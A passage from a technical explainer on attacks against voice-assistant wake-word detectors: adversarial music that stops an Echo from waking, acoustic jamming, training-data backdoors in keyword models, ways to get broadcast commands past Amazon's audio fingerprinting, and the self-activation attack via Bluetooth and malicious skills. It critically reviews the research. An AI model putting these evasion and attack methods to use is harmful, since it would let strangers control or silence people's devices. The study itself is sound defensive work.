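maximise over m:  E[ L( f( r ∗ (x + g(m)) ), y ) − λ · M( x, g(m) ) ]

The melody m is the list of pitches and volumes, and g(m) is the sound the synthesiser makes from it. The recording x is drawn from the speech collection, r is the impulse response of a simulated room, and f is the stand-in. L and y are defined as before. Because the melody has to work for all the recordings, it is a universal perturbation.

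M is a penalty based on psychoacoustic masking. At each frequency, the computer compares the music's level with the loudest level the speech would hide. If the speech would hide music up to 50 dB, music at 56 dB has an excess of 6 dB, while music at 45 dB adds no penalty. M is the average excess, and λ sets how much M counts.

This penalty can't make the attack inaudible, because speech masks other sounds only while somebody is speaking, and the music also plays before and after. One NeurIPS reviewer, a guitarist, called the music "quite loud", thought it sounded more like steel drums than a guitar, and doubted that many people would choose to listen to it.

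The room simulator models each wall as an acoustic mirror. It adds a copy of the source behind the wall, and sound from this copy arrives later and weaker, as a real reflection would. Li and colleagues report that the music lost its effect on the Echo when they left out the room simulation, though they give no figures. They also based the simulated rooms on the distances and angles they later tested, so the results don't show how well the music would work at other distances and angles.

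As written, the formula also applies the same room response to the speech and the music. In a real room, the two responses would differ because the talker and the laptop are in different places. The attack worked despite this simplification.

### What happened to the Echo

Li and colleagues varied the music's level, its distance from the Echo, the talker's distance and the angle between the two sources, which made 108 arrangements. They kept the music no louder than the speech. In each arrangement, a woman and a man each said "Alexa" five times, at about 70 dBA on average, for a total of 1,080 attempts to wake the device. The totals below are sums of the results the paper lists for each arrangement.

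| Music level | Wake-ups with laptop at 4.7 ft | At 6.2 ft | At 7.7 ft | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 7% |
| 60 dBA | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 10% |
| 50 dBA | 15 of 90 | 22 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 23% |
| 40 dBA | 33 of 90 | 35 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 40% |

In a separate summary of 100 trials, the Echo's recall under attack was 0.10 and its F1 was 0.110, down from 0.925. The summary doesn't give the music's level or position. Across all 1,080 attempts, the Echo woke 20% of the time, so the summary roughly matches the results at 60 dBA.

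Most surprisingly, the Echo still missed 60% of the wake words when the music played at 40 dBA, even though the speech was nominally 30 dB louder, with a thousand times the power. Music this quiet can't simply have drowned out the speech. But Li and colleagues also say that the attack stopped working below 40 dBA, which would be abrupt, since the effect weakens only gradually from 70 to 40 dBA.

The talker's position mattered less. The Echo woke 23% of the time with the talker 4.2 feet away and 16% at 10.2 feet. It woke 16% of the time when the laptop was in the same direction as the talker, 21% when it was at a right angle and 23% when it was on the opposite side. Beamforming would produce this pattern, but it made little difference even though this Echo had seven microphones.

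When the music started mattered far more. With the laptop 7.7 feet away at 70 dBA, the Echo woke in all 90 attempts if the music started one second after the wake word, because the detector had already received the whole word. It woke in none of 90 if the music started one second before, and in 4 of 90 if the music played in a loop. An attacker would therefore play the music continuously, without needing to know when someone would speak. The main test, at the same distance and level, recorded 14 wake-ups rather than 4, which gives an idea of how much the counts varied between runs.

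The researchers also tested three kinds of ordinary sound at that distance and level. The Echo woke in 89 of 90 attempts during popular guitar pieces from YouTube, in 89 during random music from the same synthesiser, and in 86 during random single notes. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked for a comparison with other sounds from the synthesiser, since recorded guitar music differs from the attack in many ways. The extra tests show that the attack depended on the particular notes the computer chose, because plucked synthetic notes don't generally stop an Echo from waking.

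### Typical noise and the worst noise

The Echo's success with ordinary music is the kind of result that noise training should produce, while its failure with the computed melody reflects a different objective. In the notation used earlier for noise training, the two calculations are:

noise training, minimise over θ:  E over s and n of L( f_θ(s + α · n), y )

attack, maximise over m:  E over s and r of L( f_θ( r ∗ (s + g(m)) ), y )

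Both calculations average over the speech s, but only noise training averages over the interfering sound. The attacker looks for a single sound that makes the error large.

A very simple detector shows how much more effective crafted noise can be than random noise. Suppose the detector multiplies each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio by a weight, adds up the results and wakes the device if the total passes a threshold. Random noise raises some of these products and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out. An attacker who knows the weights can shape the noise so that every sample lowers the total. At the same power, this moves the total about 126 times (√16,000) as far as random noise typically does, so random noise would need 42 dB more power to have the same effect.

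This simple detector also helps with the question of whether noise training causes the weakness. If w is the list of weights, x the audio and n random noise with variance σ² in each sample, the average squared error is:

E[ (w · (x + n) − y)² ] = (w · x − y)² + σ² · ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights, so training on noise makes them smaller. Smaller weights reduce the effect of random noise and of computed noise by the same factor. The attack therefore does less damage, but it is still 126 times as effective as random noise of equal power. In this case, noise training reduces the weakness rather than causing it.

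Real detectors are not linear, so the question has to be tested experimentally. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four types of speech recogniser in three ways: with background noise, reverberation and speed changes; with speed changes only; and with no alterations. The recognisers trained with noise also resisted adversarial attacks better. Some of the improvement may have come from reverberation, which was part of the same training condition.

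Experiments on images support this. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that training with random noise greatly reduced adversarial errors in a simple, controlled visual task. But *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes image classifiers trained on noise that still made many errors on slightly altered versions of most test images.

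The Echo study can't settle the question, because Li and colleagues tested only one device and didn't know how it had been trained. They would have needed to compute a melody against each of two detectors that were identical except that one had been trained with music. Training on real songs could still have a side effect that training on random noise doesn't, such as making the detector rely on a few features that songs seldom disturb. On present evidence, it is more likely that noise training helps somewhat, but not enough.

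A device maker could instead train against the worst sound directly:

minimise over θ:  E over s of [ the largest L( f_θ(s + δ), y ) for any permitted δ ]

This is the aim of adversarial training, which may make a model worse on ordinary inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise in which the model must withstand most perturbations rather than all of them. That would suit a device that faced only household noise, but an attacker would search for the perturbations that the model is not required to withstand.

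Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *AudiDoS*, compared random and computed noise more directly, using a classifier they had trained to recognize 35 spoken words. They limited both kinds of noise to the same amplitude, about 33 dB below the peaks of the speech. While computing the noise, they shifted it in time at random so that its effect would not depend on when someone spoke. On digital files, the classifier misclassified 3.4% of words without noise, 24.2% with random noise and 63.2% with computed noise that was not aligned with the speech.

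They then played words from a portable loudspeaker 30 cm from the microphone while a phone beside the microphone repeated one second of noise. The error rates were 20% without noise, 36% with random noise and 72% with computed noise. When they played the words from another phone instead, the rates were 37%, 37% and 68%. Poor loudspeakers and the room caused many errors even without noise, but computed noise caused many more errors than random noise. This was a white-box attack at close range, and mistaking one word for another counted as an error, so the rates can't be compared directly with missed wake words on an Echo.

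### Problems with the evidence from the Echo

The precision that Li and colleagues report for the attacked Echo is hard to explain. If all 100 trials contained a wake word, a recall of 0.10 means that the Echo detected ten of them, and a precision of 0.11 means that it woke about 91 times. It would therefore have raised 81 false alarms, or about eight for each correct detection. Yet the researchers write that "False Positives are relatively uncommon". The reported F1 score of 0.110 doesn't quite fit either, since a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.10 give 0.105.

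The course report suggests a possible explanation for the low precision on the Echo. Li and colleagues had already obtained a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.10 when they added the music digitally to the stand-in's input. The stand-in labels each moment of a recording as wake word or not, so a detection slightly too early or too late can count as a false positive. An Echo gives no such labels and either wakes or doesn't. The low precision would make sense if the researchers somehow scored the Echo the same way, but this is a guess.

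The problem has little effect on the main finding. Ten correct detections out of 100 with no false alarms would give a precision of 1 but an F1 of only 0.18. The counts of missed wake words are easier to interpret than either score, and they support the claim that the music kept the Echo from responding.

Li and colleagues counted how often Alexa responded, so their results don't show exactly which model failed. The person speaking would also have received no response if the Echo had detected a wake word and Amazon's servers had then rejected it. The cloud model would have checked audio that included the music, so the music might have affected that model as well. The small detector is the more likely point of failure, because the researchers computed the music on a copy of its design.

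The attack also transferred surprisingly well. The stand-in and the Echo had the same F1 of 0.110 under attack, although the Echo had seven microphones, unknown weights and far more training data. Perturbations usually lose some of their effect on a model they weren't computed for. One NeurIPS reviewer found it "rather surprising" that such a simple attack worked so well. Another gave weight to the researchers' video, which shows the attack and the sound-level meter.

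Two people in one home provided all the voices for the 1,080 attempts, and each arrangement had only ten attempts. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the differences between neighbouring arrangements mean little. The contrast between 14 or fewer wake-ups in 90 and at least 86 in 90 is much too large to be chance, but it could depend on the two voices, the room or the laptop. The researchers also tried two other sets of loudspeakers but reported only the results from the laptop, which worked best.

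The experiment lacked a useful control, which was to play the same notes in a different order. This would have kept their frequencies but disrupted any more specific pattern. The computer may have chosen notes with most of their energy at the frequencies of "Alexa", in which case the melody would mask the word as any noise in that range would. The meter would not show this, because it gives one level for all frequencies together. The results at 40 dBA are evidence against simple masking, since the music was so much quieter than the speech, but a shuffled melody would have been a better test.

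### Attacks on wake-word detectors since 2019

The closest thing to a replication used only digital files. In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the same Amazon network with public recordings of "Alexa" and noise from kitchens, offices and cafés. Their version missed 7% of wake words at a rate of one false alarm per ten hours. They computed several universal perturbations, including adversarial music, and all of them made the network perform worse. A second network, with an added stage modelled on the brain's auditory cortex, was harder to attack.

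This confirms that the published design is vulnerable to music of this kind. It doesn't confirm the result on the Echo, because Kavalerov and colleagues attacked their own network with full access to its weights and played nothing through a loudspeaker. They described the music as much more subtle than their other perturbations, which people could hear even at 25 dB quieter than the speech.

Wake words can also be jammed without using the detector to compute a perturbation. *Towards Reactive Acoustic Jamming for Personal Voice Assistants* (Cheng, Bagci and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a device that recognises the beginning of "Alexa" and immediately plays noise over the rest. White noise over the last 60% of the word prevented detection every time, even at a tenth of the speech's power. Café noise had almost no effect unless it was louder than the speech.

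They tested PocketSphinx, an open-source recogniser, on a Raspberry Pi, using digital mixtures of noise and a synthetic voice. Kavalerov and colleagues cite a benchmark by the speech company Picovoice in which PocketSphinx missed 48% of wake words at one false alarm in ten hours, compared with 6% for Picovoice's own detector. White noise may well be less effective against an Echo. But the experiment shows why the 2019 study needed to compare its results with ordinary music, because a weak detector can fail under noise that nobody has optimised.

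Sagi, Sankar and Roedig (2024) found in *Personal Voice Assistant wake word jamming* that a signal lasting 2 milliseconds could reliably prevent waking if it came at the right moment. Such a short signal is hard to notice, but the jammer has to react while the person is still speaking, whereas adversarial music can play in a loop. The same researchers also trained detectors to resist jamming, in *Adversarial training to prevent wake word jamming in Personal Voice Assistants* (2024), and to recognise it, in *Detection of wake word jamming* (2024).

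*Safeguarding Voice Privacy* (2024) describes using noise at 16 to 22 kHz, mostly too high for adults to hear, to protect against unwanted recording. The researchers tested it against wake commands at 1, 3 and 6 feet. Like the ultrasonic commands described earlier, this method exploits distortion in the microphone, so we can learn little from it about the detector's own weaknesses.

An attacker might also tamper with a detector before it reaches the home. In *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added altered recordings to the training data of three keyword models so that the models would give a chosen answer whenever the audio contained a particular change of pitch and a masking sound. The attack worked almost 90% of the time on average, with less than 1% of the data altered. This supports the earlier conjecture that someone could train a detector to miss "Alexa" during a certain jingle,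 although the attacker would need access to the manufacturer's training data.

Much other work has different aims. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) describes FakeWake, a method for finding phrases that wake an assistant by mistake, the opposite error to missing the wake word. *VIC-KD* (2023) presents a way to train small keyword models that resist perturbations. *DUAP* (2026) describes universal perturbations against speech recognition and speaker identification, which come after the wake word.

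Nobody appears to have published another test of adversarial music on a real Echo since 2019, including on the models now on sale. These models have different chips, and the newest Echo Dot has four microphones and a filter for background noise. Any of these changes might weaken the attack, and Amazon may also have replaced the detector. Li and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could play the original music to a current Echo. If the device still woke, this would show only that the 2019 melody no longer works, because an attacker today would compute a new one using a more recent stand-in for Amazon's detector.

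## Advertisements that say the wake word, and devices told to ignore them

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second advertisement in which an actor dressed as an employee said, "Okay, Google: What is the Whopper burger?" Viewers' Google Home speakers woke up and read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. These detectors worked correctly, unlike the Echo's under adversarial music. Price (2017), in *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, writes that one of Google's own Super Bowl commercials had already woken devices, apparently by accident. Burger King seems to have been the first major company to wake devices on purpose.

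Google blocked the advertisement after about three hours. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that a Google Home then lit up when the advertisement played but stayed silent, so the block came after wake-word detection. The speaker still read out the Wikipedia line if somebody asked for the definition of a "Whopper burger". Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) also reports that the advertisement no longer worked but a real person still got an answer. This suggests that Google matched the sound of the advertisement rather than its words. Business Insider's *Burger King is defying Google's attempt to stifle its latest ad* gives the same explanation, although Google didn't answer the Review-Journal's request for comment.

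Burger King aired altered versions during two late-night talk shows that night, and these woke the speakers again. Adland's *Burger King redubs "Connected Whopper" ad, triggers Google devices again* counted at least three versions, including one with a woman's voice and one with a squeaky, chipmunk-like voice. Business Insider called the change very slight, which describes the script better than the sound. Burger King said the new versions "100% triggered" the devices. That figure is the company's own, but Price also reports that altered versions got past the block that evening.

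### How Amazon recognises a recording

Amazon has the same problem with its own advertising. Its 90-second advertisement for the 2018 Super Bowl contained the word "Alexa" ten times, according to Stone's *Why Your Echo Won't Perk Up During Amazon's Super Bowl Ad* (2018). To keep Echos from responding, Amazon compares what they pick up with audio fingerprints of known recordings. Amazon's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, published before the 2019 game, explains the calculation. The calculation builds on a song-identification method from Haitsma and Kalker's *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (2002).

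The program first divides the sound into short overlapping time windows and measures the energy in a series of frequency bands within each window. The result is a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other. It then goes through the grid in two-by-two blocks, each covering two neighbouring bands in two successive windows, and reduces each block to one bit:

d = [ E(n, m) − E(n, m+1) ] − [ E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1) ]

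bit = 1 if d is greater than 0, otherwise 0

E(n, m) is the logarithm of the energy in window n and band m. The first bracket is the lower band's lead over the upper one in the current window, and the second is its lead in the previous window. If the lead is 4 units now and was 2 before, d is 2 and the bit is 1. The fingerprint keeps only the sign of d, so it records whether the lead grew or shrank but not by how much.

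This makes the fingerprint robust to some of the changes a television introduces. Turning up the volume adds the same amount to all four values, which cancels out. If the television's loudspeaker always weakens the upper band by 3 units, that cancels too, because it affects both windows equally. Room reflections and household noise change from one window to the next, so they don't cancel and flip some of the bits.

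Haitsma and Kalker used 33 bands between 300 and 2,000 Hz, which give 32 bits per window. A new window starts every 11.6 milliseconds, and 256 windows make a block of 8,192 bits lasting about three seconds. *Methods and devices for ignoring similar audio being received by a system*, an Amazon patent by Rosen, Rodehorst and colleagues (2017), gives nearly the same settings as an example.

To compare two fingerprints, the program counts the bits that differ and divides by the total, which gives the bit error rate. Two unrelated recordings differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Amazon reports that two separate utterances of "Alexa" also differ in about 50% of their bits. A rate well below 50% means that both fingerprints come from the same recording.

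### The chance of a false match

Amazon doesn't publish the bit error rate below which it declares a match. In an example with a threshold of 35% and 8,192 bits, Rosen and colleagues put the probability that two unrelated sounds match at 3.6 × 10⁻²⁰.

A simplified calculation shows where a number like this comes from. Unrelated fingerprints have an average bit error rate of 0.5, and the question is how far below that chance alone could push it:

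z = (0.5 − threshold) · √N ÷ (0.5 · k)

N is the number of bits, and z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the threshold. If the bits were independent, k would be 1 and z would be about 27, which corresponds to a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

But successive bits are often the same, because each 0.37-second window in Haitsma and Kalker's design shares 31/32 of its audio with the next. The 8,192 bits therefore contain much less evidence than 8,192 independent coin tosses. If the overlap triples the standard deviation of the error rate, k is 3, z is about 9 and the probability is roughly 7 × 10⁻²⁰. This is close to the patent's figure, which suggests that Rosen and colleagues allowed for the overlap.

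Shorter recordings are much less reliable. Half a second, about the length of the wake word, gives 43 windows and 1,376 bits. With the same threshold and k, z drops to 3.7 and the probability rises to about one in 10,000. If the system compared every request with a thousand such recordings, it would wrongly reject about one genuine request in ten. It therefore also needs the audio around the wake word.

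Noise has a similar effect because it raises the bit error rate of a true match towards 50%, so the threshold has to rise too. Moving the threshold from 35% to 42.5% halves its distance from the 50% expected by chance, and a match then needs four times as many bits to be equally reliable. Amazon confirms that it can match noisy audio but needs a longer fingerprint.

### Checks on the device and in the cloud

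On most Echo devices, the first check happens after the detector finds "Alexa" but before the device wakes. The device compares the audio with a small set of known commercials. Its processor can't handle a long list, so Amazon generally includes only commercials it expects to be on television at the time.

If the device finds no match, it wakes and streams the audio to Amazon's servers, which hold a much larger set of fingerprints. The servers can also use the words after "Alexa", which gives them more bits to compare. Rosen and colleagues describe running this comparison alongside speech recognition, so that a match can stop the request before the assistant answers. After a match, the servers signal the device to close the audio stream and turn off its blue lights, according to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*.

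Neither list helps when a talk-show host jokes about Alexa without warning. To catch these cases, Amazon's servers compare each request with a fraction of the others that arrive at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, Amazon treats it as a broadcast. The matches must come from other customers because two Echos in one home can pick up the same person. Rosen and colleagues consider it very unlikely that people in two homes would say the same command at the same time over the same background noise.

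Amazon averages the matching fingerprints and keeps the result in a small cache. The servers can then reject the same audio when somebody watches the programme later, even if no other requests arrive at that moment. The first few devices to pick up a live broadcast have little or nothing to match against, so some of them will probably respond.

In 2018, Amazon said that "as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices" would not respond to such a broadcast. *Alexa disguises her name?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the full statement. The figure refers to fingerprints that Amazon creates during an unannounced broadcast, but VentureBeat later applied it to all the fingerprinting methods together. Amazon didn't explain how it measured the figure, and "as many as" makes it a best case. At that rate, if a joke reached a million Echos, between 100,000 and 200,000 would still respond.

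Fingerprinting works better when Amazon has the recording in advance. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, its current guidance for advertisers, Amazon asks for the final audio at least 12 business days before a television broadcast and at least four before an online release. Advertisers must also supply the schedule and the number of views they expect. Amazon doesn't explain why it needs the audience figures, but they would help it choose commercials for the short list on the device.

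The three seconds before and after "Alexa" must contain distinguishable sound at about the same volume as the word, so the process "will not work reliably" if an advertisement begins with "Alexa". This fits the calculation above, because silence provides few useful bits and the wake word alone provides too few. Amazon also advises against using the wake word in advertisements that play on an Echo, because it has no reliable way to stop the device from waking itself.

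### Signals that mark a wake word as false

An advertiser could instead add a signal to the recording that makes devices ignore the advertisement. *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017), a patent that Amazon filed in September 2014, describes both methods. In the second, the advertisement contains a sound that people can't hear, for instance because its frequency is too high. When a device detects a wake word, it also checks for this sound and cancels the command if the sound is present.

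*Preventing Unwanted Activation Of A Device* (O'Malley, Rosenwald and Zaucha, 2021), a patent application from the cable company Comcast, describes a similar system. Software searches a programme for wake words and inserts a marker beside each one, or throughout the programme. The marker might be a randomly generated signal above 20,000 Hz. Different markers can make the device ignore commands for different lengths of time.

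Unlike fingerprints, markers require the device to store only a few signals, however many advertisements there are, and they work immediately for new advertisements. But a marker has to survive broadcasting and the television's loudspeaker, and the device has to be able to record it. Audio sampled 16,000 times per second, a common rate for speech, can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz. O'Malley and colleagues' application includes a version with several microphones, one of which is set up to detect the marker. Neither patent document is evidence that a company has used such a signal in a product.

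The only evidence that Amazon altered the sound of its commercials so that Echos would ignore them is an anecdote. Stone reports that around early 2017 a Reddit user called Asphyhackr examined Alexa commercials in audio-editing software and found that the sound between 3,000 and 6,000 Hz was unusually weak. The user suspected that this made Echos ignore the wake word. To test the idea, Asphyhackr recorded someone saying "Alexa", weakened the same frequencies and played the recording next to an Echo, which didn't wake.

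Weakening the high frequencies may simply have damaged the word so much that the detector missed it, without any special rule about gaps. The "x" in "Alexa" ends in an "s" sound, which has much of its energy at those frequencies. Stone's account doesn't give the number of trials or mention a recording with a different band removed, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Language Log examined the ten instances of "Alexa" in Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl advertisement and found no such gap. This quick check of a single advertisement doesn't rule out that Amazon had used gaps earlier. An Amazon spokeswoman also told Stone that the company "alters" its Alexa advertisements to reduce false responses. Fingerprinting requires no alteration beyond suitable sound around the wake word, so it's somewhat unclear what else Amazon was doing.

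### Getting a command past the check

All these checks cancel a wake word that the detector has already accepted. To make a recording work as a command, someone has to satisfy the detector without matching any fingerprint on the list. This is fairly easy because the detector should accept "Alexa" in any voice, while a fingerprint identifies one recording. Burger King did it just by using a new voice, without access to Google's models or a computed perturbation.

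Even a small change to the original recording may be enough to prevent a fingerprint match. Haitsma and Kalker's design divides the range from 300 to 2,000 Hz into 33 logarithmically spaced bands, each about one semitone wide. Raising the pitch by a semitone therefore moves the contents of every band into the next one, and the bits no longer line up unless the system also tries shifted copies. The wake-word detector would probably still respond, because it has to handle both high and low voices.

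Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, tested how well three other fingerprinting systems withstand such changes. Audfprint uses a classical method that looks for features in the spectrum, while PTC and GraFPrint use neural networks. The researchers stored fingerprints of nearly 45,000 recordings by 110 speakers, then altered 1,100 recordings in each experiment and measured the share of fingerprints that each system matched correctly.

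| Altered recording | audfprint | PTC | GraFPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech raised by half a semitone | 0.1% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Speech raised by one semitone | 0% | 42.0% | 98.0% |
| Speech with simulated reverberation | 27.8% | 47.6% | 77.2% |
| Speech with background noise at 5 dB SNR | 33.6% | 35.9% | 59.9% |
| Music with background noise at 5 dB SNR | 63.4% | 93.9% | 98.3% |

A pitch shift of half a semitone, about 3% in frequency, defeated the classical system completely. Amazon's published method is also classical but computes its bits differently, so the exact figures don't apply to it. The results for noise and reverberation also matter, because the sound of every television advertisement crosses a room before it reaches an Echo. All three systems did much worse on speech than on music, although the neural systems' music results come from earlier papers with different data.

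A neural fingerprint could handle changes of pitch, but it would take more computing time. GraFPrint needed about 130 milliseconds per second of audio on a fast Apple computer, compared with less than 3 for audfprint. It still wouldn't reliably recognize the same line read by a new actor. When the neural systems matched the wrong recording, it was more likely to be one by the same speaker than one with the same words.

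Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe also describe transcribing the audio and comparing the text with the advertisement's script. This would catch the advertisement even if a new voice read the script. It could also reject a viewer who repeated the question from the advertisement, so they suggest also comparing some of the words before and after the command.

Amazon compares requests from different customers, which makes it harder for a national broadcaster to evade detection. An altered advertisement doesn't match the stored original, but it produces matching requests from every home where it wakes a device, so the servers should recognise Burger King's chipmunk version soon after it wakes the first few Echos. The comparison doesn't protect a single household from an attacker who plays a new recording only there, because no other home sends a matching request. An online advertiser might also send each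 viewer a copy with a slightly different pitch or voice so that no two requests match, though nobody appears to have tested this against Amazon's system. A model that distinguishes live from recorded speech wouldn't need a matching recording in either case.

### Using the check to silence a user

An attacker might instead try to trigger the veto while the owner is speaking, to make the device ignore a genuine request. Fingerprinting makes this difficult because the fingerprint of each new "Alexa" from the owner differs from every stored one in about half its bits, even if the owner imitates the advertisement. Adding more recordings to the list doesn't change that, nor does having three accomplices submit the same sound at the same time. If a match does occur, the device cancels that request and goes back to waiting for the wake word.

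There are two possible exceptions, both conjectures. In the first, an attacker removes "Alexa" from a known advertisement and plays the rest, and the owner says "Alexa" during the gap. If the system compares six and a half seconds of sound and the owner's voice fills only half a second, about 92% of the audio still comes from the advertisement, so the whole clip could match it. But the owner would have to speak at just the right moment, and Amazon could prevent the problem by also requiring the wake word itself to match.

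The other involves people who speak through a communication aid. If the aid plays the same synthetic "Alexa" every time, the sound is in effect a recording, and audio from several customers with the same aid might match. False matches should be rare, because the customers' commands and background noise would usually differ.

A general marker signal would be far more dangerous because it isn't tied to a particular recording. The device ignores any wake word that comes with the marker, including one spoken by the owner. An attacker could record the marker from an advertisement and play it continuously in a home. With O'Malley and colleagues' timed markers, a single short signal might block commands for a while. The owner couldn't hear the signal and would know only that the assistant had stopped responding.

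Unlike adversarial music, a marker attack would not need a copy of the detector, only a microphone and a loudspeaker that can handle the marker's frequencies. Retraining the detector wouldn't stop the attack, because the device is supposed to ignore a marked wake word. Using a different random marker for each advertisement wouldn't help much if devices kept accepting the old ones.

Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe's patent also describes cancelling commands that arrive when an advertisement is scheduled to air. A device that relied on the time alone would ignore anyone who spoke during the broadcast, even if the television was off.

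The gap that Asphyhackr suspected, between 3,000 and 6,000 Hz, would be much harder to exploit in this way, because an attacker can add sound to a room but can't easily remove those frequencies from a person's voice. However, ordinary household noise could fill the gap and let the advertisement wake the device.

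## Commands an Echo played to itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) showed in *Alexa Versus Alexa* that an Echo Dot would carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. They made the device play recordings that contained the wake word and a command, and it switched off lights, called phone numbers and bought products on Amazon. An Echo has an exact copy of everything it plays, but not of outside sounds such as television advertisements, so its own output should be the easiest sound for it to ignore.

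Here the Echo accepted a wake word it should have rejected, whereas adversarial music makes it miss a real one. A false acceptance is more serious because it can let a stranger control the device, while a missed wake word only leaves the device unresponsive to its owner. The recordings needed only ordinary synthetic speech, without a computed perturbation.

### How the recordings reached the loudspeaker

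Esposito and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about Alexa's models and had no loudspeaker of their own in the home. A visitor could pair a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth in about 25 seconds, without a PIN. That device could reconnect later without pairing again. The researchers did this from outside three homes, up to 8 metres away and through up to two walls.

A remote attacker would instead need the owner to open a malicious skill, which is a third-party app for Alexa that runs on a server. The owner might open it by mistake if its name sounded like another skill's. The skill could then play the attacker's radio station on many Echos at once. Amazon offered radio skills only in the United States, so Esposito and colleagues measured success rates over Bluetooth. They published no comparable rates for the remote attack.

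Other skills can play short audio clips, but these were of little use for the attack. The Echo paused such a clip when it detected a wake word, so the command that followed usually didn't play. When playing Bluetooth or radio audio, the Echo only lowered the volume.

### Why echo cancellation did not prevent this

Echo cancellation leaves some of the Echo's own sound in the signal that reaches the detector, mainly because the loudspeaker distorts the sound. This residual echo covers the owner's voice when the Echo plays a song, and it contains a quieter "Alexa" when the Echo plays that word.

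Suppose the Echo's output reaches its microphones at 80 dB and the canceller removes 30 dB. The wake word is then at 50 dB, which is 20 dB above the background noise in a quiet room at 30 dB. That is easy for a detector trained to find faint wake words under loud music. Reducing the volume further may not help much, since detectors like those described earlier largely disregard volume.

The device therefore also needs self-wake suppression, a rule for rejecting wake words that come from its own loudspeaker. Esposito and colleagues couldn't establish whether the Echo Dot had one. At Amazon, Cornell and colleagues built a classifier that receives the playback signal and learns to ignore speech that is also in it. This classifier might have rejected these commands, but nobody outside Amazon seems to know whether the Echo Dot used anything similar.

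Some evidence suggests that the path through the loudspeaker and canceller damages more delicate sounds. Esposito and colleagues also used a published tool to hide commands in songs. At one setting, 83.5% of these songs woke the Echo when another loudspeaker played them, but none did when the Echo played them itself. At stronger settings, no more than 16% of the versions of any song woke the Echo even once. The attack therefore relied on speech that anyone in the room could hear.

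### Volume and success rates

Esposito and colleagues measured the attack on a third-generation Echo Dot. They confirmed that it also worked on the fourth generation but gave no success rates. They generated seven phrases in ten synthetic voices and played each about twelve times in each position. The table shows the best voice at volume 5 out of 10. Scores are success rates in tenths, rounded up, so 23% scores 3 and 97% scores 10.

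| Phrase | On an open surface | Near a wall | Among other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "What time is it?" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Turn off the light" | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| "Call mom" | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| "Call mom", without the volume drop | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Calling a phone number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a phone number, without the volume drop | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The Echo detected the wake word almost every time but often failed to recognize the command. When an Echo detects a wake word, it lowers its playback volume to pick up the owner's voice, which in this case made the rest of the recording quieter. Short commands often succeeded because the Echo took a moment to lower the volume, and faster voices fit more words into that time. Nearby objects helped by reflecting more of the sound back to the microphones.

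The results in the rows without the volume drop depend on a second flaw. Over Bluetooth, the researchers could stop the Echo from turning the playback down, apparently because it wrongly registered that nothing was playing. This roughly doubled the average success rate. The method didn't work with radio skills, so a remote attacker would have been limited to the lower rates.

Turning up the Echo's volume didn't reliably help the attack. One voice asking the time near a wall scored 2 at volume 5 but 10 at volumes 3 and 4. Esposito and colleagues don't explain this, though a small loudspeaker distorts speech more at high volume. Below volume 3, the attack became less reliable because the further drop in volume made the rest of the command inaudible.

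The study's best-known figure, a 99% success rate, applies to an Echo standing among other objects, with the second flaw in use. "Call mom" scored 9 in that position, meaning it worked at most 90% of the time, so the 99% is presumably an average that includes easier phrases such as the wake word alone. In separate tests of complete actions, also with the second flaw, the Echo switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts and correctly called a phone number in 11 of 15. All five attempts to buy something succeeded, although one bought the wrong product. Confirmation prompts didn't stop these actions, because a recorded "yes" can answer them.

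Some recordings stopped working when the researchers played them repeatedly, then worked again after a few minutes or after someone moved the Echo. Esposito and colleagues suspect a defence against replayed audio. The echo canceller could also explain why moving the device helped, since it would have to adapt to a new path from the loudspeaker to the microphones. But slightly altered recordings kept working, which fits a replay defence better.

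### What people in the home noticed

Esposito and colleagues replaced the owners' device in three households with their own Echo. Everyone in the same room or the next one heard the commands, usually even through a closed door. The exception was the household that kept the volume at 3, where a person behind a closed door couldn't make out the words and thought someone was talking outside. Nobody further away could make out the commands. An attacker would therefore have to wait until the owners were out or asleep.

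The researchers also used a third flaw, which let a malicious skill stay open in silence for more than an hour. Normally a skill closes if the user doesn't answer within eight seconds. The malicious skill passed each request to the real Alexa and read out the answer, so the household seemed to be talking to Alexa as usual. It captured all 41 requests the participants made. All the participants noticed that the replies were slow, but they blamed a bug, and only one restarted the device. Three households are too few for a reliable detection rate, though the result suggests that people are used to odd behaviour from Alexa.

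### What Amazon fixed

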